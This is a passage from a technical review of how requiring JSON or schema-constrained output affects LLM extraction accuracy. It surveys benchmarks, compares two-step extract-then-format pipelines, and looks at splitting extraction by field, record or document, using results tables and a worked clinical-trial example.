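*LitXBench* (Chong and Colindres, 2026) sets a much harder task. Models had to extract 1,426 measurements from 19 papers on alloys and link each one to the right material and the steps that produced that material. They normally wrote Python code that builds the records, but in a second test they had to write JSON instead. If the output failed validation, the model received the error and tried again.

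| Model | F1, JSON | F1, code | Attempts, JSON | Attempts, code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.63 | 0.65 | 3.6 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5 mini | 0.65 | 0.68 | 3.5 | 2.5 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.76 | 0.74 | 3.1 | 2.6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 2.2 | 1.5 |
| GPT-5.2 | 0.69 | 0.73 | 2.0 | 1.5 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.76 | 0.77 | 2.2 | 1.5 |

The differences in F1 are at most 0.04, about the size of the variation between runs. JSON needed more attempts with every model, so the gap might be wider without retries. But Python code is also a strict format, so the test can't show whether both formats reduce accuracy compared with prose. Chong and Colindres also compared a flat schema with one in which materials refer to the materials they were made from, and neither was consistently better.

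### Large schemas and long outputs

Size also causes problems. Two unrelated benchmarks are called ExtractBench. The one that requires null for unanswered fields is from LlamaIndex, which sells extraction software. The other is from Contextual AI and has 35 PDF documents of five types. Six models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic extracted data from all 35, with the schema in the prompt.

| Document type | Fields in schema | Levels of nesting | Tokens in correct output | Valid outputs |
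|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit agreements | 13 | 3 | 883 | 67% |
| Résumés | 31 | 4 | 3,222 | 62% |
| Sports results | 12 | 6 | 3,416 | 90% |
| Company financial reports | 369 | 4 | 24,418 | 0% |
| Research papers | 16 | 5 | 25,366 | 39% |

All the failures on credit agreements came from the two Claude models, whose interface rejected PDFs of more than 100 pages, while the other four models always produced valid output. The sports results schema has the most levels and the highest overall rate of valid output, so deep nesting did little harm. The results on research papers suggest that output length matters more than the number of fields, because their schema has only 16 fields but requires lists of a hundred or more citations. Five schemas are too few to settle this, especially since the financial reports have both the most fields and a very long output.

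Verma hardly ever saw broken syntax, but it does occur when outputs are this long. Of the 103 invalid outputs, 31 had a comma before a closing bracket, which a program can easily delete. Another 41 were empty, and 9 stopped partway through.

Schema mode lowered the overall share of valid outputs from 51% to 37%. Most of the drop came from the résumés, where every provider rejected the schema outright and valid outputs fell from 26 to zero, so the drop is weaker evidence against constrained decoding than it looks. Results for the other documents were mixed. GPT-5's share of correct fields fell from 87% to 70% on credit agreements but rose from 0% to 32% on research papers, where GPT-5.2's share rose from 6% to 51%.

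None of these failures can be used to measure a format tax, because there was no plain-text version to compare them with. A model could also stop early when writing a plain list of several hundred citations, since that would still run to thousands of tokens.

*ScrapeGraphAI-100k* (Brach, Vinciguerra and colleagues, 2026) contains 93,695 web page extractions requested by real users, 87% of them done by GPT-4o mini. Overall, 96.5% of the outputs fit their schema, but the share fell to about 65% for schemas with 200 or more keys and to 20% for those with seven or more levels of nesting. Such schemas are rare, since one template for books' tables of contents accounts for at least half the data, and the correlation between complexity and failure is weak across the whole collection.

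The team then ran two newer models on 2,761 of these tasks. The table groups the tasks by a complexity score that combines measures such as depth and number of keys. The F1 columns compare the field names in the output with those in a reference output from GPT-5 nano, so they don't measure whether the values are right.

| Complexity score | Tasks | GPT-5.6, valid | GPT-5.6, field-name F1 | Sonnet 4.6, valid | Sonnet 4.6, field-name F1 |
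|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 50 | 493 | 99.6% | 0.98 | 99.0% | 0.97 |
| 50–100 | 905 | 99.2% | 0.94 | 98.1% | 0.93 |
| 100–200 | 892 | 99.1% | 0.92 | 99.0% | 0.90 |
| 200–500 | 347 | 97.7% | 0.91 | 98.0% | 0.87 |
| 500–1,000 | 92 | 95.7% | 0.86 | 91.2% | 0.86 |
| Over 1,000 | 32 | 84.4% | 0.65 | 100% | 0.73 |

Both models produced valid output for about 97–98% of seven-level schemas, so the sharp drop at that depth has disappeared. Agreement on the field names still falls as schemas grow. Anthropic's schema mode rejected 29 of the 32 schemas behind Sonnet's 100% in the last row, and Brach and colleagues had to rerun them in plain JSON mode.

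The team manually checked GPT-5 nano's reference outputs on 100 tasks. All of them fit the schema, but 32% of the values needed correcting.

Very small models have trouble with much simpler requests. According to *VAREX* (2026), a benchmark for extracting data from documents, format failures outweigh reading errors in models with fewer than 4 billion parameters. Some return the schema itself, and others leave most fields empty. At 800 million parameters, accuracy on the first quarter of a schema's fields was 2.1 times that on the last quarter.

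Larger and more recent models can still drop records from long documents. LlamaIndex's *ExtractBench* tested Gemini 3.5 Flash in June and July 2026, using a single schema-mode call to extract all the data from a document. The model's F1 was 87.9% on documents of up to 10 pages, 69.8% on those of 11 to 50 pages and 27.9% on longer ones. It mostly left out whole records rather than misreading them. On tables of more than a thousand rows, it scored 1.5%.

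Coding agents, which can write programs and reread the document, stayed much more accurate. On the longest documents, Claude Opus 4.8 scored 88.1% and GPT-5.5 scored 78.9%. The comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of working in several passes, because the agents also used larger models. LlamaIndex's own product came first overall.

### When to expect a loss

The evidence supports a rough rule that starts with how well the model does the same task in plain text. The rule's accuracy thresholds come from Fan's experiments, which were mostly on mathematics, so they are only a starting point for extraction.

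| Situation | What to expect from asking for JSON |
|---|---|
| Plain-text accuracy of about 90% or more, with a small schema | Little or no loss, except perhaps where the model must track which value belongs to what |
| Plain-text accuracy below about 70%, with a demanding schema and no thinking mode | A loss of ten points or more is possible |
| Values that need calculation or matching, with no room to reason first | A loss even in a fairly strong model, and possibly a very large one |
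| An output of many thousands of tokens | Missing records or broken JSON, which plain text alone may not prevent |
| Hundreds of fields or an unusual schema | The provider's schema mode may reject the request |

The trial output has 15 values and is about 200 tokens long. A current model that thinks before it answers should lose little or no accuracy by writing it as JSON. With a small model that doesn't think, the builder should check the placebo group's mean age and the three sample sizes first. If the report described 500 groups, the main danger would be missing records, whatever the output format.

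## Extracting first and formatting second

When requiring a format lowers a model's accuracy, the obvious remedy is to split the task into two steps and leave the format out of the extraction prompt. Researchers have tried several versions of this pipeline since 2024, but most of the tests that compare them with a one-step prompt use mathematics or logic problems.

### The trial report in three prompts

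For the trial report, the first prompt asks only for the facts:

> List the patient groups in the report below, in the order they first appear. For each group, give its name, number of patients, mean age in years, country, and the day its hospital opened enrolment. Where you have to match a value to a group or convert a unit, write out how. If the report does not give a value, say so.

Good notes would look something like this:

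> The trial enrolled 412 children in total. The high-dose group in Lyon, France, had 162 patients, the first of the three sizes, with a mean age of 7.2 years. Its enrolment opened on 3 March 2021. The low-dose group in Porto, Portugal, had 128 patients, the second size, with a mean age of 6.9 years. Its enrolment opened on 14 June 2021, since "the same year" means 2021. The placebo group in Graz, Austria, had 122 patients, the third size, with a mean age of 78 months, or 6.5 years. Its opening date is not in the report. Follow-up ended on 30 September 2022.

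The end of follow-up and the total are both correct, but the database has no field for either, and a careless formatter could put the follow-up date in the empty enrolment field. A second prompt removes them:

> Remove everything from these notes except the requested values for the patient groups. Leave those values exactly as they are.

This clean-up step comes from Li, Ramprasad and Zhang (2024), in *A Simple but Effective Approach to Improve Structured Language Model Output*. They noticed that GPT-3.5 often lists items along with a note that the items don't belong. When they asked it for the diseases in a sentence about cancer patients, it included dehydration and infection, with a note that neither is a specific disease. Such entries made the later formatting harder.

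The third prompt asks for the format:

> Convert the notes below to a JSON object with a single key, "groups", that holds one record per group, in the same order as the notes. Give each record exactly these fields, in this order: group_name (string), sample_size (integer), mean_age (number), country_code (two-letter ISO code), enrolment_date (YYYY-MM-DD). Use only the information in the notes. Do not correct, calculate or add any value. Write null for any value that is marked in the notes as missing from the report. Return only the JSON.

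By this point the model has found every value, matched each one to what it describes, and converted the months to years. Only the country codes, the date format and the JSON remain.

The builder also has to decide whether to include the report in the third prompt. A formatter given the report may fill a gap in the notes, but it may also extract the values again and replace the ones in the notes. Without the report, it has less opportunity to add facts.

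### Three kinds of formatter

An ordinary model call can read notes in any layout, but nothing guarantees that it will write valid JSON or copy the values faithfully. Constrained decoding guarantees the format but not the copying. A program can do both, provided that the notes follow a layout it can read. If the first prompt also asks for one labelled value per line, the notes on the placebo group might be:

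```
group: placebo
patients: 122
mean age in years: 6.5
country: Austria
enrolment opened: not given
```

This is a format too, but a light one, with no brackets, quotation marks or nesting. Once a program has split each line at the colon, it needs little more than this to build the record:

```python
record = {
    "group_name": notes["group"],
    "sample_size": int(notes["patients"]),
    "mean_age": float(notes["mean age in years"]),
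    "country_code": COUNTRY_CODES[notes["country"]],
    "enrolment_date": to_iso_date(notes["enrolment opened"]),
}
```

Here COUNTRY_CODES is a lookup table of countries and their codes, and to_iso_date is a short function that rewrites a date or returns null for "not given". With a correct table, this program can't turn Austria into AU. But it is less flexible than a model. If the notes contain "Republic of Austria" and the table doesn't, the program stops with an error, while a model would probably still give the right code.

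### The early test on extraction

Li and colleagues compared the pipeline, which they call Generate and Organize, with a one-step prompt. They had GPT-3.5 find names of a given kind in four datasets: news articles (people, places and organisations), two sets of biomedical abstracts, and papers on polymers. The output had to be a one-column Markdown table, and both methods extracted one kind of name at a time.

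The team calculated F1 for full matches, which require the exact phrase, and for partial matches, which accept an overlap, such as "the White House" for "White House". On average, the pipeline raised partial-match F1 from 57.4 to 66.4 (a relative gain of 15.8%) and full-match F1 from 47.1 to 52.9 (12.1%). The table also includes results with one part of the pipeline removed, either the line "Let's think step by step" or the clean-up.

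| Dataset | One-step | Pipeline | Pipeline without step-by-step line | Pipeline without clean-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (news), partial | 47.4 | 65.7 | 65.7 | 70.0 |
| BC5CDR (biomedical), partial | 70.3 | 76.1 | 66.3 | 74.2 |
| NCBI Disease (biomedical), partial | 65.0 | 69.4 | 56.5 | 64.8 |
| PolyIE (polymers), partial | 46.7 | 54.5 | 45.5 | 51.0 |
| Average, partial | 57.4 | 66.4 | 58.5 | 65.0 |
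| Average, full | 47.1 | 52.9 | 46.9 | 50.6 |

Without the step-by-step line, the pipeline scores about the same as the one-step prompt. This doesn't show that the reasoning produced the whole gain and the split none of it, because the one-step prompt included the step-by-step line too. According to the appendix, it also had the same wording as the pipeline and its own clean-up request. The listings for both methods label the step-by-step line as optional. Li and colleagues write that the two methods differ only in where the instruction about the table appears.

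If the baseline did include the line, both sides of the main comparison have the reasoning instruction, and the 9-point gain comes from the split and the extra call it needs. In that case, the comparison without the line is uneven, because the line was removed only from the pipeline. The experiment lacks a one-step prompt without the line, which would show how much reasoning helps when the model must also produce the table. My best guess is that GPT-3.5 reasons less when it has to produce a table in the same answer, but these scores can't confirm that.

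Results also differed between the datasets, which the averages don't show. On the news articles, the pipeline beat the one-step prompt by 18 points with or without the step-by-step line. On the three scientific datasets, the pipeline scored below the one-step prompt without that line. The news articles account for three quarters of the average gain in full matches, and full-match F1 fell slightly on NCBI Disease.

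The clean-up raised partial-match precision on NCBI Disease from 68% to 85% and lowered recall from 62% to 59%. On the news articles, F1 was higher without the clean-up. Builders who consider missing values worse than extra ones may want to leave it out.

### Linked facts and other models

In a second experiment by the same team, GPT-3.5 had a task closer to binding, which was to find related items, such as an organisation and the place where it is based. Both methods include the step-by-step line in their prompts and neither has a separate clean-up, so the comparison is between one call and two. Average partial-match F1 over three datasets rose from 26.7 with one call to 34.3 with two, a relative gain of 28.5%.

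Li and colleagues report a gain of 7.6% in full matches, which is probably too low. They give the one-step prompt an F1 of 0.387 on one dataset, but the precision and recall printed beside it, 0.261 and 0.324, give an F1 of 0.289. If the F1 is 0.289, the gain is about 26%.

Other models gained less. Splitting the search for names into two steps lowered Llama 2 7B's average partial-match F1 by about 3 points. The Llama 2 models rarely explained their answers, so their first-step notes contained little more than a one-step answer would, and the second step added another chance to make a mistake. Mistral 7B and Mixtral wrote explanations and improved more consistently. All these models date from 2023, and the team didn't test JSON.

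### A second call or thinking mode

Lee and colleagues tested a two-step approach on newer open models, using the same maths, science and logic questions they had used to measure the format tax. The model answered freely in the first call and reformatted its answer in the second. This did significantly better than the one-step prompt in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format, and significantly worse in two. The average gain was 6.8 points.

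Only part of that gain is recovered format tax. Averaged over the six models, one-step answers scored about 5 points below free-form answers, while two-step answers scored about 2 points above them. Copying alone would not make the answers more accurate. The second call's prompt included the task as well as the first answer, so the model may have corrected some mistakes, or the scorer may have found answers more easily in structured output. On an extraction task, a formatter that reconsiders the values can correct errors but can also introduce them.

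Thinking mode achieves a similar separation in one call. It improved 43 of the 72 combinations and worsened 11, with an average gain of 9.2 points. On maths it improved 22 of 24 and worsened none, but on the logic puzzles it improved 13 and worsened 8. The average gain also includes any general benefit of thinking, so a fairer test of the format tax compares free-form and formatted answers that both follow a reasoning trace. The average difference in that test was close to zero.

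The traces suggest that this is because the models reasoned first, much as they would have for a free-form answer. The length of the traces depended mostly on the question, not on whether the prompt asked for a format, and at most 3% of their sentences mentioned formatting. For writing tasks, thinking didn't reliably reduce the loss in quality, but a second call recovered part or most of it.

### Notes and JSON in the same response

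A model without thinking mode can also write notes and then JSON in a single response. Fan tested this in *Capacity, Not Format* with a two-phase prompt, in which the model thinks first and formats second. The table shows accuracy on the 100 hard maths problems. These runs are separate from the earlier experiments, so the baselines differ slightly.

| Model | Free-form | Reasoning inside the JSON | Reasoning first, then JSON |
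|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 91.0% | 92.0% | 94.0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Delaying the JSON recovered 87% of GPT-4o mini's loss and 80% of Haiku's. The GPT-4o mini result is more informative because most of Haiku's loss came from the token limit. GPT-4o scored higher with the two-phase prompt than in free form, possibly because the short free-form prompt gave it less guidance.

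Fan also tried two separate rounds, in which the model reasoned and then submitted its answer through a function call. Haiku scored 86%, GPT-4o 51% and GPT-4o mini 59%, compared with 84%, 59% and 55% for the delay within one response. Neither arrangement was consistently better, so the order of the work seems to matter, not the number of calls.

The practical drawback of a single response is that the notes would break the schema, so a builder can't enforce it on the whole output. The constraint has to start after the notes.

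### Switching the constraint on late

One solution is to generate a free draft and then run constrained decoding with the draft in the prompt. Reddy, Walker and colleagues (2026), in *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs*, call this draft-conditioned constrained decoding. Their argument for it starts from the feasible mass, α, which is the total probability that the model gives to the tokens the grammar allows. They measure the distortion from constrained decoding by

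total distortion = average over outputs of [log(1/α₁) + log(1/α₂) + … + log(1/α_T)],

where T is the number of tokens. In the earlier country-code example, the grammar allowed AU and AT, with probabilities of 0.50 and 0.30. So α was 0.80, and the step adds log(1/0.80) = 0.22. After AU, the grammar allowed only the closing quotation mark, with a probability of 0.02, which adds another 3.9. If the prompt contains a draft with "Austria (AT)", the model will probably give AT nearly all the probability from the start, and both steps add almost nothing.

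The formula measures how far the constraint pushes the model from what it would have written, not how often the answer is wrong. Forcing an opening bracket on a model that was about to write "The answer is" adds a lot of distortion, even though the bracket is correct. Reddy and colleagues argue that such forced openings also disrupt the model's later choice of answer. In their example, the model must solve 3(2x − 1) = 81 using a schema with only an answer field. Constrained decoding gave 27, while drafting first led to the correct answer, 14. But 27 is 81 divided by 3, the first step of the solution, so the model may just have lacked room for the remaining steps.

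The table shows the share of correct answers on 500 competition maths problems.

| Model | Free-form | Schema in prompt, not enforced | Enforced from the start | Draft first, then enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | 24.6% | 20.6% | 6.0% | 19.8% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 45.6% | 41.4% | 15.0% | 38.2% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 54.2% | 50.3% | 33.4% | 46.8% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 71.4% | 71.2% | 43.6% | 52.8% |
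| Llama 3.1 8B | 39.2% | 38.0% | 28.6% | 35.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 76.0% | 70.8% | 47.6% | 58.6% |

The draft helped every model. On school maths, it raised the smallest model's accuracy from 15.2% to 39.0% and the largest model's from 86.4% to 95.2%. The formatter can be smaller than the model that writes the draft. A 7B model with a 1.5B formatter scored about 91% on school maths, more than the 14B model under constrained decoding alone.

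On the competition problems, though, every model gave more correct answers when the schema was in the prompt but not enforced. Many of those answers were in the wrong format. When Reddy and colleagues also required a valid format, their prompt-only method scored only 47.0% with the 14B model. In these tests, enforcement by the decoder caused most of the accuracy loss, whereas Lee and colleagues traced most of the loss to the prompt. A builder whose outputs are nearly always valid without enforcement may get better results by leaving it off.

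Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking Before Constraining*, fit the draft and the constrained output into one call. The model writes freely until it produces a trigger token, and the software then enforces the schema. In their first version, either an opening curly bracket or the token that ends an answer triggered the switch. But brackets can also occur in the middle of the reasoning, and switching there cut the reasoning short. When only the end token triggered the switch, Qwen3.5 9B's accuracy on school maths rose from 61.9% to 93.4%.

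The same experiment compared two ways of formatting the same reasoning. A larger model that read the finished reasoning and picked out the answer got 92.1% of those problems right, slightly less than the triggered constraint. The gap was wider on some other tasks. When Gemma 2 9B had to choose a diagnosis from a list of 49, accuracy was 53.0% with constrained decoding from the start, 50.1% with the trigger and 22.9% with a second model as the formatter. The second model sometimes wrote an introductory phrase before the diagnosis, so a correct choice was marked wrong because the scoring required an exact match.

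### Leaving the format to a program

Zabolotnii (2026), in *LLM StructCore*, used ordinary code for the final formatting. The task was to fill in a 134-item form from hospital notes on patients with breathlessness. Typically only about 12 items had a value, and the rest had to be marked "unknown".

In the first stage, a model summarises the notes under nine headings, such as vital signs and medications. The summary is JSON, but each heading holds plain text like "Heart Rate: 105 bpm (tachycardic)". The program then works in four steps:

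1. It splits the text into names and values.
2. It matches each name to an item on the form, using lists of abbreviations and synonyms.
3. It derives some items from others and drops certain values that lack supporting evidence. For example, it accepts active cancer only if the summary mentions cancer together with a sign of activity, such as chemotherapy.
4. It converts each value to the form's vocabulary, here "tachycardic", and fills all remaining items with "unknown".

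With Mistral Large 3 as the first stage, the system reached an F1 of 0.654 on 80 English documents and 0.691 on their Italian originals. It scored 0.63 on the hidden English test, where the best entry scored 0.68. The evidence checks cut false positives on four troublesome items from 46 to 14.

Zabolotnii also tried Claude as the second stage. Claude wrote "present" where the form requires "y", and its unsupported values varied from run to run. The program avoided both problems, but the paper has no scores for the Claude version, so the size of the advantage is unclear. The paper also lacks a full comparison with the one-step approach. In preliminary tests, a model with 4 billion parameters produced invalid JSON more than 30% of the time when asked for all 134 fields, whereas in a ten-document trial, the nine-heading summary parsed every time.

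A model can also do well as the second stage when the first stage collects evidence instead of answers. In *Assay-Aware BindingDB* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), one call gathers passages about a laboratory method from a paper and labels each with its source, and a second call writes JSON from those passages alone. On 120 papers, the F1 for deciding which fields have a value was 0.947 to 0.987, depending on the method. When both the output and the answer key had a value, the values matched in meaning 91–99% of the time. These are good results for long papers, but there was no one-step prompt for comparison, so we can't tell whether splitting the task produced them.

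### How errors pass between the steps

The formatter inherits the mistakes in the notes, and clean JSON can make them harder to notice. In the trial report, they would pass through like this:

| Fault in the notes | Likely result in the JSON |
|---|---|
| The low-dose group has no country | Null or a guess, unless the formatter can also see the report |
| The first two sample sizes are swapped | The same swap, in valid JSON |
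| "162, 128 and 122 respectively", copied as it stands | The formatter has to match the sizes to the groups itself |
| The placebo group's mean age is still in months | 78, if the formatter obeys the instruction not to calculate |
| The end of follow-up is still there | Possibly a false enrolment date |

In the third row, the split only moved the binding to the second step. To avoid this, the first prompt has the model write out how it matches each value.

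Omissions are the hardest errors to repair. In Zabolotnii's Italian test, the summaries never mentioned a foreign body in the airways, which caused 11 misses that no later rule could recover. The paper attributes more than 85% of all errors to facts the first stage missed, but its counts don't support that, because the main English run has 170 false positives and only 128 misses. Some false positives came from the program, such as its rule for inferring heart disease from a patient's treatment, which contributed to 13 false positives in the Italian test.

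A model can also introduce errors while formatting. Nguyen and colleagues found one case in which the reasoning ended in "$52,500" but the JSON contained 52, and another in which 0 became 30, though both answers were already wrong before formatting. The second models sometimes improved an answer instead, for example by removing stray hyphens between letters. That raises the score on a puzzle, but a formatter that improves answers may also "correct" a sample size that is unusual but accurate.

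### The break-even condition

A split pays if the accuracy it gains by extracting in free text exceeds what it loses in formatting. Let A be the share of values that are right in the free-text notes, c the share of those that reach the final output intact, and B the value accuracy of the one-step prompt. If the formatter never repairs a wrong value, splitting pays when

A × c > B.

If the extraction step gets 90% of values right in its notes and the formatting step carries over 98% of those, the pipeline gets 0.90 × 0.98 = 88% right. This is better than a one-step prompt that gets 85% right, but worse than one that gets 89%.

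Equivalently, the format tax, A − B, has to be larger than A × (1 − c), which is 1.8 points in the example. Claude Sonnet 4.6 lost only 0.6 points when Fan asked it for JSON on hard maths problems, so a formatter that spoiled 2% of its answers would have made things worse. GPT-4o mini lost 28 points, so it could have gained much more from splitting the task.

The carry-over rate can be much lower than 98%. In Reddy and colleagues' tests on competition maths, accuracy after the second step was 74–89% of free-form accuracy. With the 14B model, accuracy fell from 76.0% to 58.6%, which was still higher than the 47.6% from constrained decoding alone. Some of the loss may come from the scoring, because mathematical expressions are awkward to write in JSON and to compare. A sample size of 162 is much easier to copy, and a program that reads it from a labelled line should carry it over every time.

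## Dividing the extraction by field, record or document

In a two-step pipeline, the first call still does nearly all the extraction. A builder can divide that work too, by assigning different fields, records or documents to separate calls. In some tests, separate calls found many more of the facts than a single prompt did, but in others they confused values that a single prompt had kept distinct.

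The idea of dividing the task goes back to two prompting methods from 2022, and Tan and colleagues based a pipeline on them. Least-to-most prompting breaks a problem into easier questions and answers them in order, so each prompt can use the earlier answers. Decomposed prompting gives each subtask its own prompt. Extraction pipelines often run their calls in parallel instead, which is faster but prevents any call from using the others' results.

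### Four ways to divide the trial report

| Division | Calls for the trial report | What each call lacks |
|---|---|---|
| By field | Five, one per field | The other values in the same record |
| By group of fields | Two, such as sizes and ages in one, countries and dates in the other | The values in the other call |
| By record | One to list the patient groups, then three | The other groups' records |
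| By document | One, because there is only one report | Other reports on the same trial |

A call that asks only for sample sizes may return 162, 128 and 122 as a bare list, which is useless until the numbers are matched to the groups. Every call therefore has to return the group names too, and the model has to match values to groups five times instead of once. The call for enrolment dates may also return the placebo group's end-of-follow-up date as an enrolment date. A prompt that asked for both dates would have a separate field for each.

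Grouping the fields avoids some of this repetition, but a schema doesn't show which fields depend on each other. Even with a natural-looking split, such as sizes and ages in one call and countries and dates in another, both calls have to work out which hospital goes with which group, because matching the placebo group's mean age depends on the hospital in Graz.

With one call per record, the model has to identify placebo as the third group in the "respectively" sentence during the placebo call. If the placebo and low-dose calls both return 122, the duplicate can't be detected within either call. The advantage is that the model writes only five values per call, however many groups the report describes.

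Giving each document its own call keeps all the text of a one-page report together. But a long report may have to be split across several calls, and each call then lacks the text of the other parts as well as the other calls' answers. If the split falls just after the sentence about Lyon, the next call receives "14 June of the same year" without the sentence that gives the year.

Dividing by field also uses more input tokens than dividing by document, because extracting five fields in separate calls means sending the same report five times instead of once.

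### One paper at a time

Tan and colleagues tested five models on 52 research papers and ran every query in two ways. In the first, the prompt contained all 9 to 11 papers from a field, which came to 107,000 to 176,000 tokens. In the second, the model answered a version of the query for each paper separately, and a final call to the same model merged the answers. The second method took about eleven times as many calls as the first. The table shows F1 on the medium standard, except in the last two rows, which show the percentage of answers that were exactly right.

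| Query | All papers in one prompt | One paper per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single facts about the study | 69.6 | 63.0 |
| Tuples about the study | 42.5 | 43.0 |
| Single facts about methods and variables | 63.5 | 65.8 |
| Tuples about methods and variables | 38.1 | 48.3 |
| Statistics about the studies | 45.0 | 33.3 |
| Statistics about methods and variables | 2.2 | 2.7 |

The split helped most with tuples about methods and variables, which link items such as a pair of variables, a statistical method and an effect size. All five models improved on these, by between 5.5 points for Gemma 4 31B and 22.3 points for Qwen3.5 9B.

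The drop for single facts about the study is less certain, because most of it comes from MiniMax-M2.5, which fell from 66.8 to 43.4. This model's scores on these queries were also very unstable, with a standard deviation of 18 points between runs when all the papers were in one prompt. Without this model, the average drop is 2.4 points instead of 6.6.

The gain on tuples may come from the shorter input, rather than from models binding facts better when they have less to do. Each paper is only about a tenth as long as the combined prompt. The scorer also rejects any fact attributed to the wrong paper, a mistake that is hard to make when a call contains only one paper. Avoiding that mistake is a real advantage of splitting by document, but it doesn't show that the model links facts within a paper better.

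Splitting the papers improved the extracted lists but not the statistics. For methods and variables, the F1 of the merged lists rose from 45.6 to 57.4, but the models still got almost none of the final counts right. Splitting recovered more items, but for some models it added more false ones, which make a count wrong. Gemma's recall on these lists rose from 49.6% to 71.2%, while its precision fell from 69.7% to 65.6%. On statistics about the studies, such as the mean sample size, GPT-5.4 fell from 12 correct answers out of 20 to 4, although it ran only once.

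Combining documents in one prompt can lower accuracy even when the documents are short. In *Extracting Social Connections from Finnish Karelian Refugee Interviews Using LLMs* (2025), the interviews averaged 328 tokens. Putting one interview in each prompt instead of three raised the F-score by 5.3 points for GPT-4 and 1.7 for GPT-3.5. Three interviews and the instructions total only about 1,200 tokens, so a very long input can't explain the difference.

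*IndustryBench-MIPU* (2026) found a similar pattern with product images. When models received all the images of a product together instead of one at a time, most lost 15 to 34 points of recall, while precision stayed between 86% and 94%. The models missed specifications in dense tables and less prominent images. The single-image runs measured only how well the models read each image, so a working pipeline would still have to merge the results.

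### One type of item at a time

Li and colleagues also compared their GPT-3.5 pipeline, which asks for one type of name at a time, with an otherwise identical version that asks for all types at once. The table gives partial-match scores on the three datasets with more than one type.

| Dataset | All types: precision | All types: recall | All types: F1 | One type: precision | One type: recall | One type: F1 |
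|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoNLL 2003 (news) | 68% | 44% | 53.7 | 60% | 72% | 65.7 |
| BC5CDR (biomedical) | 83% | 50% | 62.0 | 78% | 74% | 76.1 |
| PolyIE (polymers) | 74% | 7% | 13.0 | 58% | 51% | 54.5 |

Asking for all types at once made the model more precise but much less complete. The worst result was on PolyIE, where GPT-3.5 found only 7% of the names. A PolyIE paragraph contains about 50 names on average, compared with one or two per text in the other datasets. This suggests that the number of items to list matters more than the number of types.

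The all-types version scored higher than the one-step prompt on the news articles (53.7 to 47.4) but lower on average. That comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of types, because the one-step prompt asks for one type at a time and also requests the table at a different point. The pipeline differs from the all-types version only in asking for one type at a time, and it scored higher on all three datasets.

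GPT-3.5 is an old model, and a stronger one may not need the task divided. *Overlap, Unique and Conflict* (2026) had models compare two accounts of the same subject and extract the pairs of sentences that agree, the pairs that conflict, the sentences unique to the first account, and the sentences unique to the second. The table shows F1 with separate prompts and with one prompt for all four.

| Items | Qwen3 8B, separate | Qwen3 8B, together | Gemma 4 31B, separate | Gemma 4 31B, together |
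|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeing pairs | 40.7 | 33.7 | 61.1 | 60.3 |
| Conflicting pairs | 22.7 | 15.9 | 48.6 | 48.7 |
| Unique to the first account | 63.7 | 41.3 | 75.6 | 74.6 |
| Unique to the second account | 64.5 | 49.7 | 76.8 | 75.3 |

Gemma lost at most 1.5 points by doing everything in one call, while Qwen lost 7 to 22. Part of Qwen's loss on conflicting pairs may come from the prompts, because its score with separate prompts there is the best of several prompting styles. Training Qwen on the combined task raised all four scores well above those from separate prompts, so the model can learn to do the four jobs together. The two models differ in more than size, so the comparison doesn't show why Qwen lost more.

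### When separate prompts do worse

The strongest evidence against dividing by field comes from a study of receipts and forms. In *Joint Extraction Matters*, Loem and Hosaka (2025) gave three models images of documents and asked for the fields either one at a time or in a single prompt. The table shows the percentage of documents on which each model got every requested field right.

| Documents | Qwen2-VL 2B, separate | Qwen2-VL 2B, together | Llama 3.2 11B, separate | Llama 3.2 11B, together | GPT-4o, separate | GPT-4o, together |
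|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Receipts, mostly amounts (CORD) | 77% | 83% | 40% | 71% | 96% | 98% |
| Receipts, four distinct fields (SROIE) | 94% | 95% | 81% | 83% | 97% | 98% |
| Forms (FUNSD) | 57% | 71% | 73% | 79% | 79% | 97% |

The single prompt was more accurate than separate prompts every time. Its advantage was small when the fields were a company name, an address, a date and a total, which are hard to mistake for one another, and larger on receipts full of similar amounts. On one receipt, the separate prompts returned the service charge as the tax. On another, they returned the subtotal three times, as the subtotal, the total and the cash paid. The single prompt got both receipts right. It also remained more accurate as the number of fields rose from two to six, while the separate prompts lost accuracy faster.

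To find out why, Loem and Hosaka measured how well two other fields predict a given field. For a field x and two others, y and z, they fitted

x = c₁y + c₂z + b

to the training receipts, where c₁, c₂ and b are constants. The fit, R², runs from 0, when y and z do not help to predict x, to 1, when they determine it exactly. They then asked for x alone and together with y and z.

| Field | Asked for together with | R² | Llama, alone | Llama, together | Qwen, alone | Qwen, together |
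|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tax | Subtotal, total | 0.99 | 60% | 80% | 69% | 80% |
| Tax | Change, menu types | 0.05 | 60% | 59% | 69% | 68% |
| Cash paid | Total, change | 0.95 | 72% | 81% | 71% | 86% |
| Cash paid | Change, menu types | 0.02 | 72% | 69% | 71% | 60% |
| Change | Total, cash paid | 0.98 | 84% | 90% | 83% | 92% |
| Change | Subtotal, tax | 0.04 | 84% | 82% | 83% | 84% |

Adding related fields to the request raised accuracy by 6 to 20 points. Adding unrelated fields made almost no difference in most cases, but it lowered Qwen's accuracy on cash paid by 11 points. A longer request therefore doesn't help unless the added fields narrow down the answer.

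Sometimes the model calculated a value instead of reading it. Llama calculated the tax on one receipt as 10% of a total of 51,300, which is right only if that total excludes tax. A calculated value can be consistent with the other fields and still differ from the one in the document, so calculating is risky when the task requires the values as stated.

Text that could fit under several headings causes similar confusion. In *ConstructCIE*, Nguyen, Lee and colleagues (2026) had models find the causes of construction accidents in 530 official reports and quote the evidence for each. The categories included faulty equipment, unsafe behaviour and poor management. With 30 worked examples in the prompt, Qwen3.5 27B scored 48.0 on exact quotations when it extracted all categories together and 41.7 with a separate prompt for each. On a looser measure that requires only the essential words, separate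 prompts scored higher, at 80.5 compared with 76.3.

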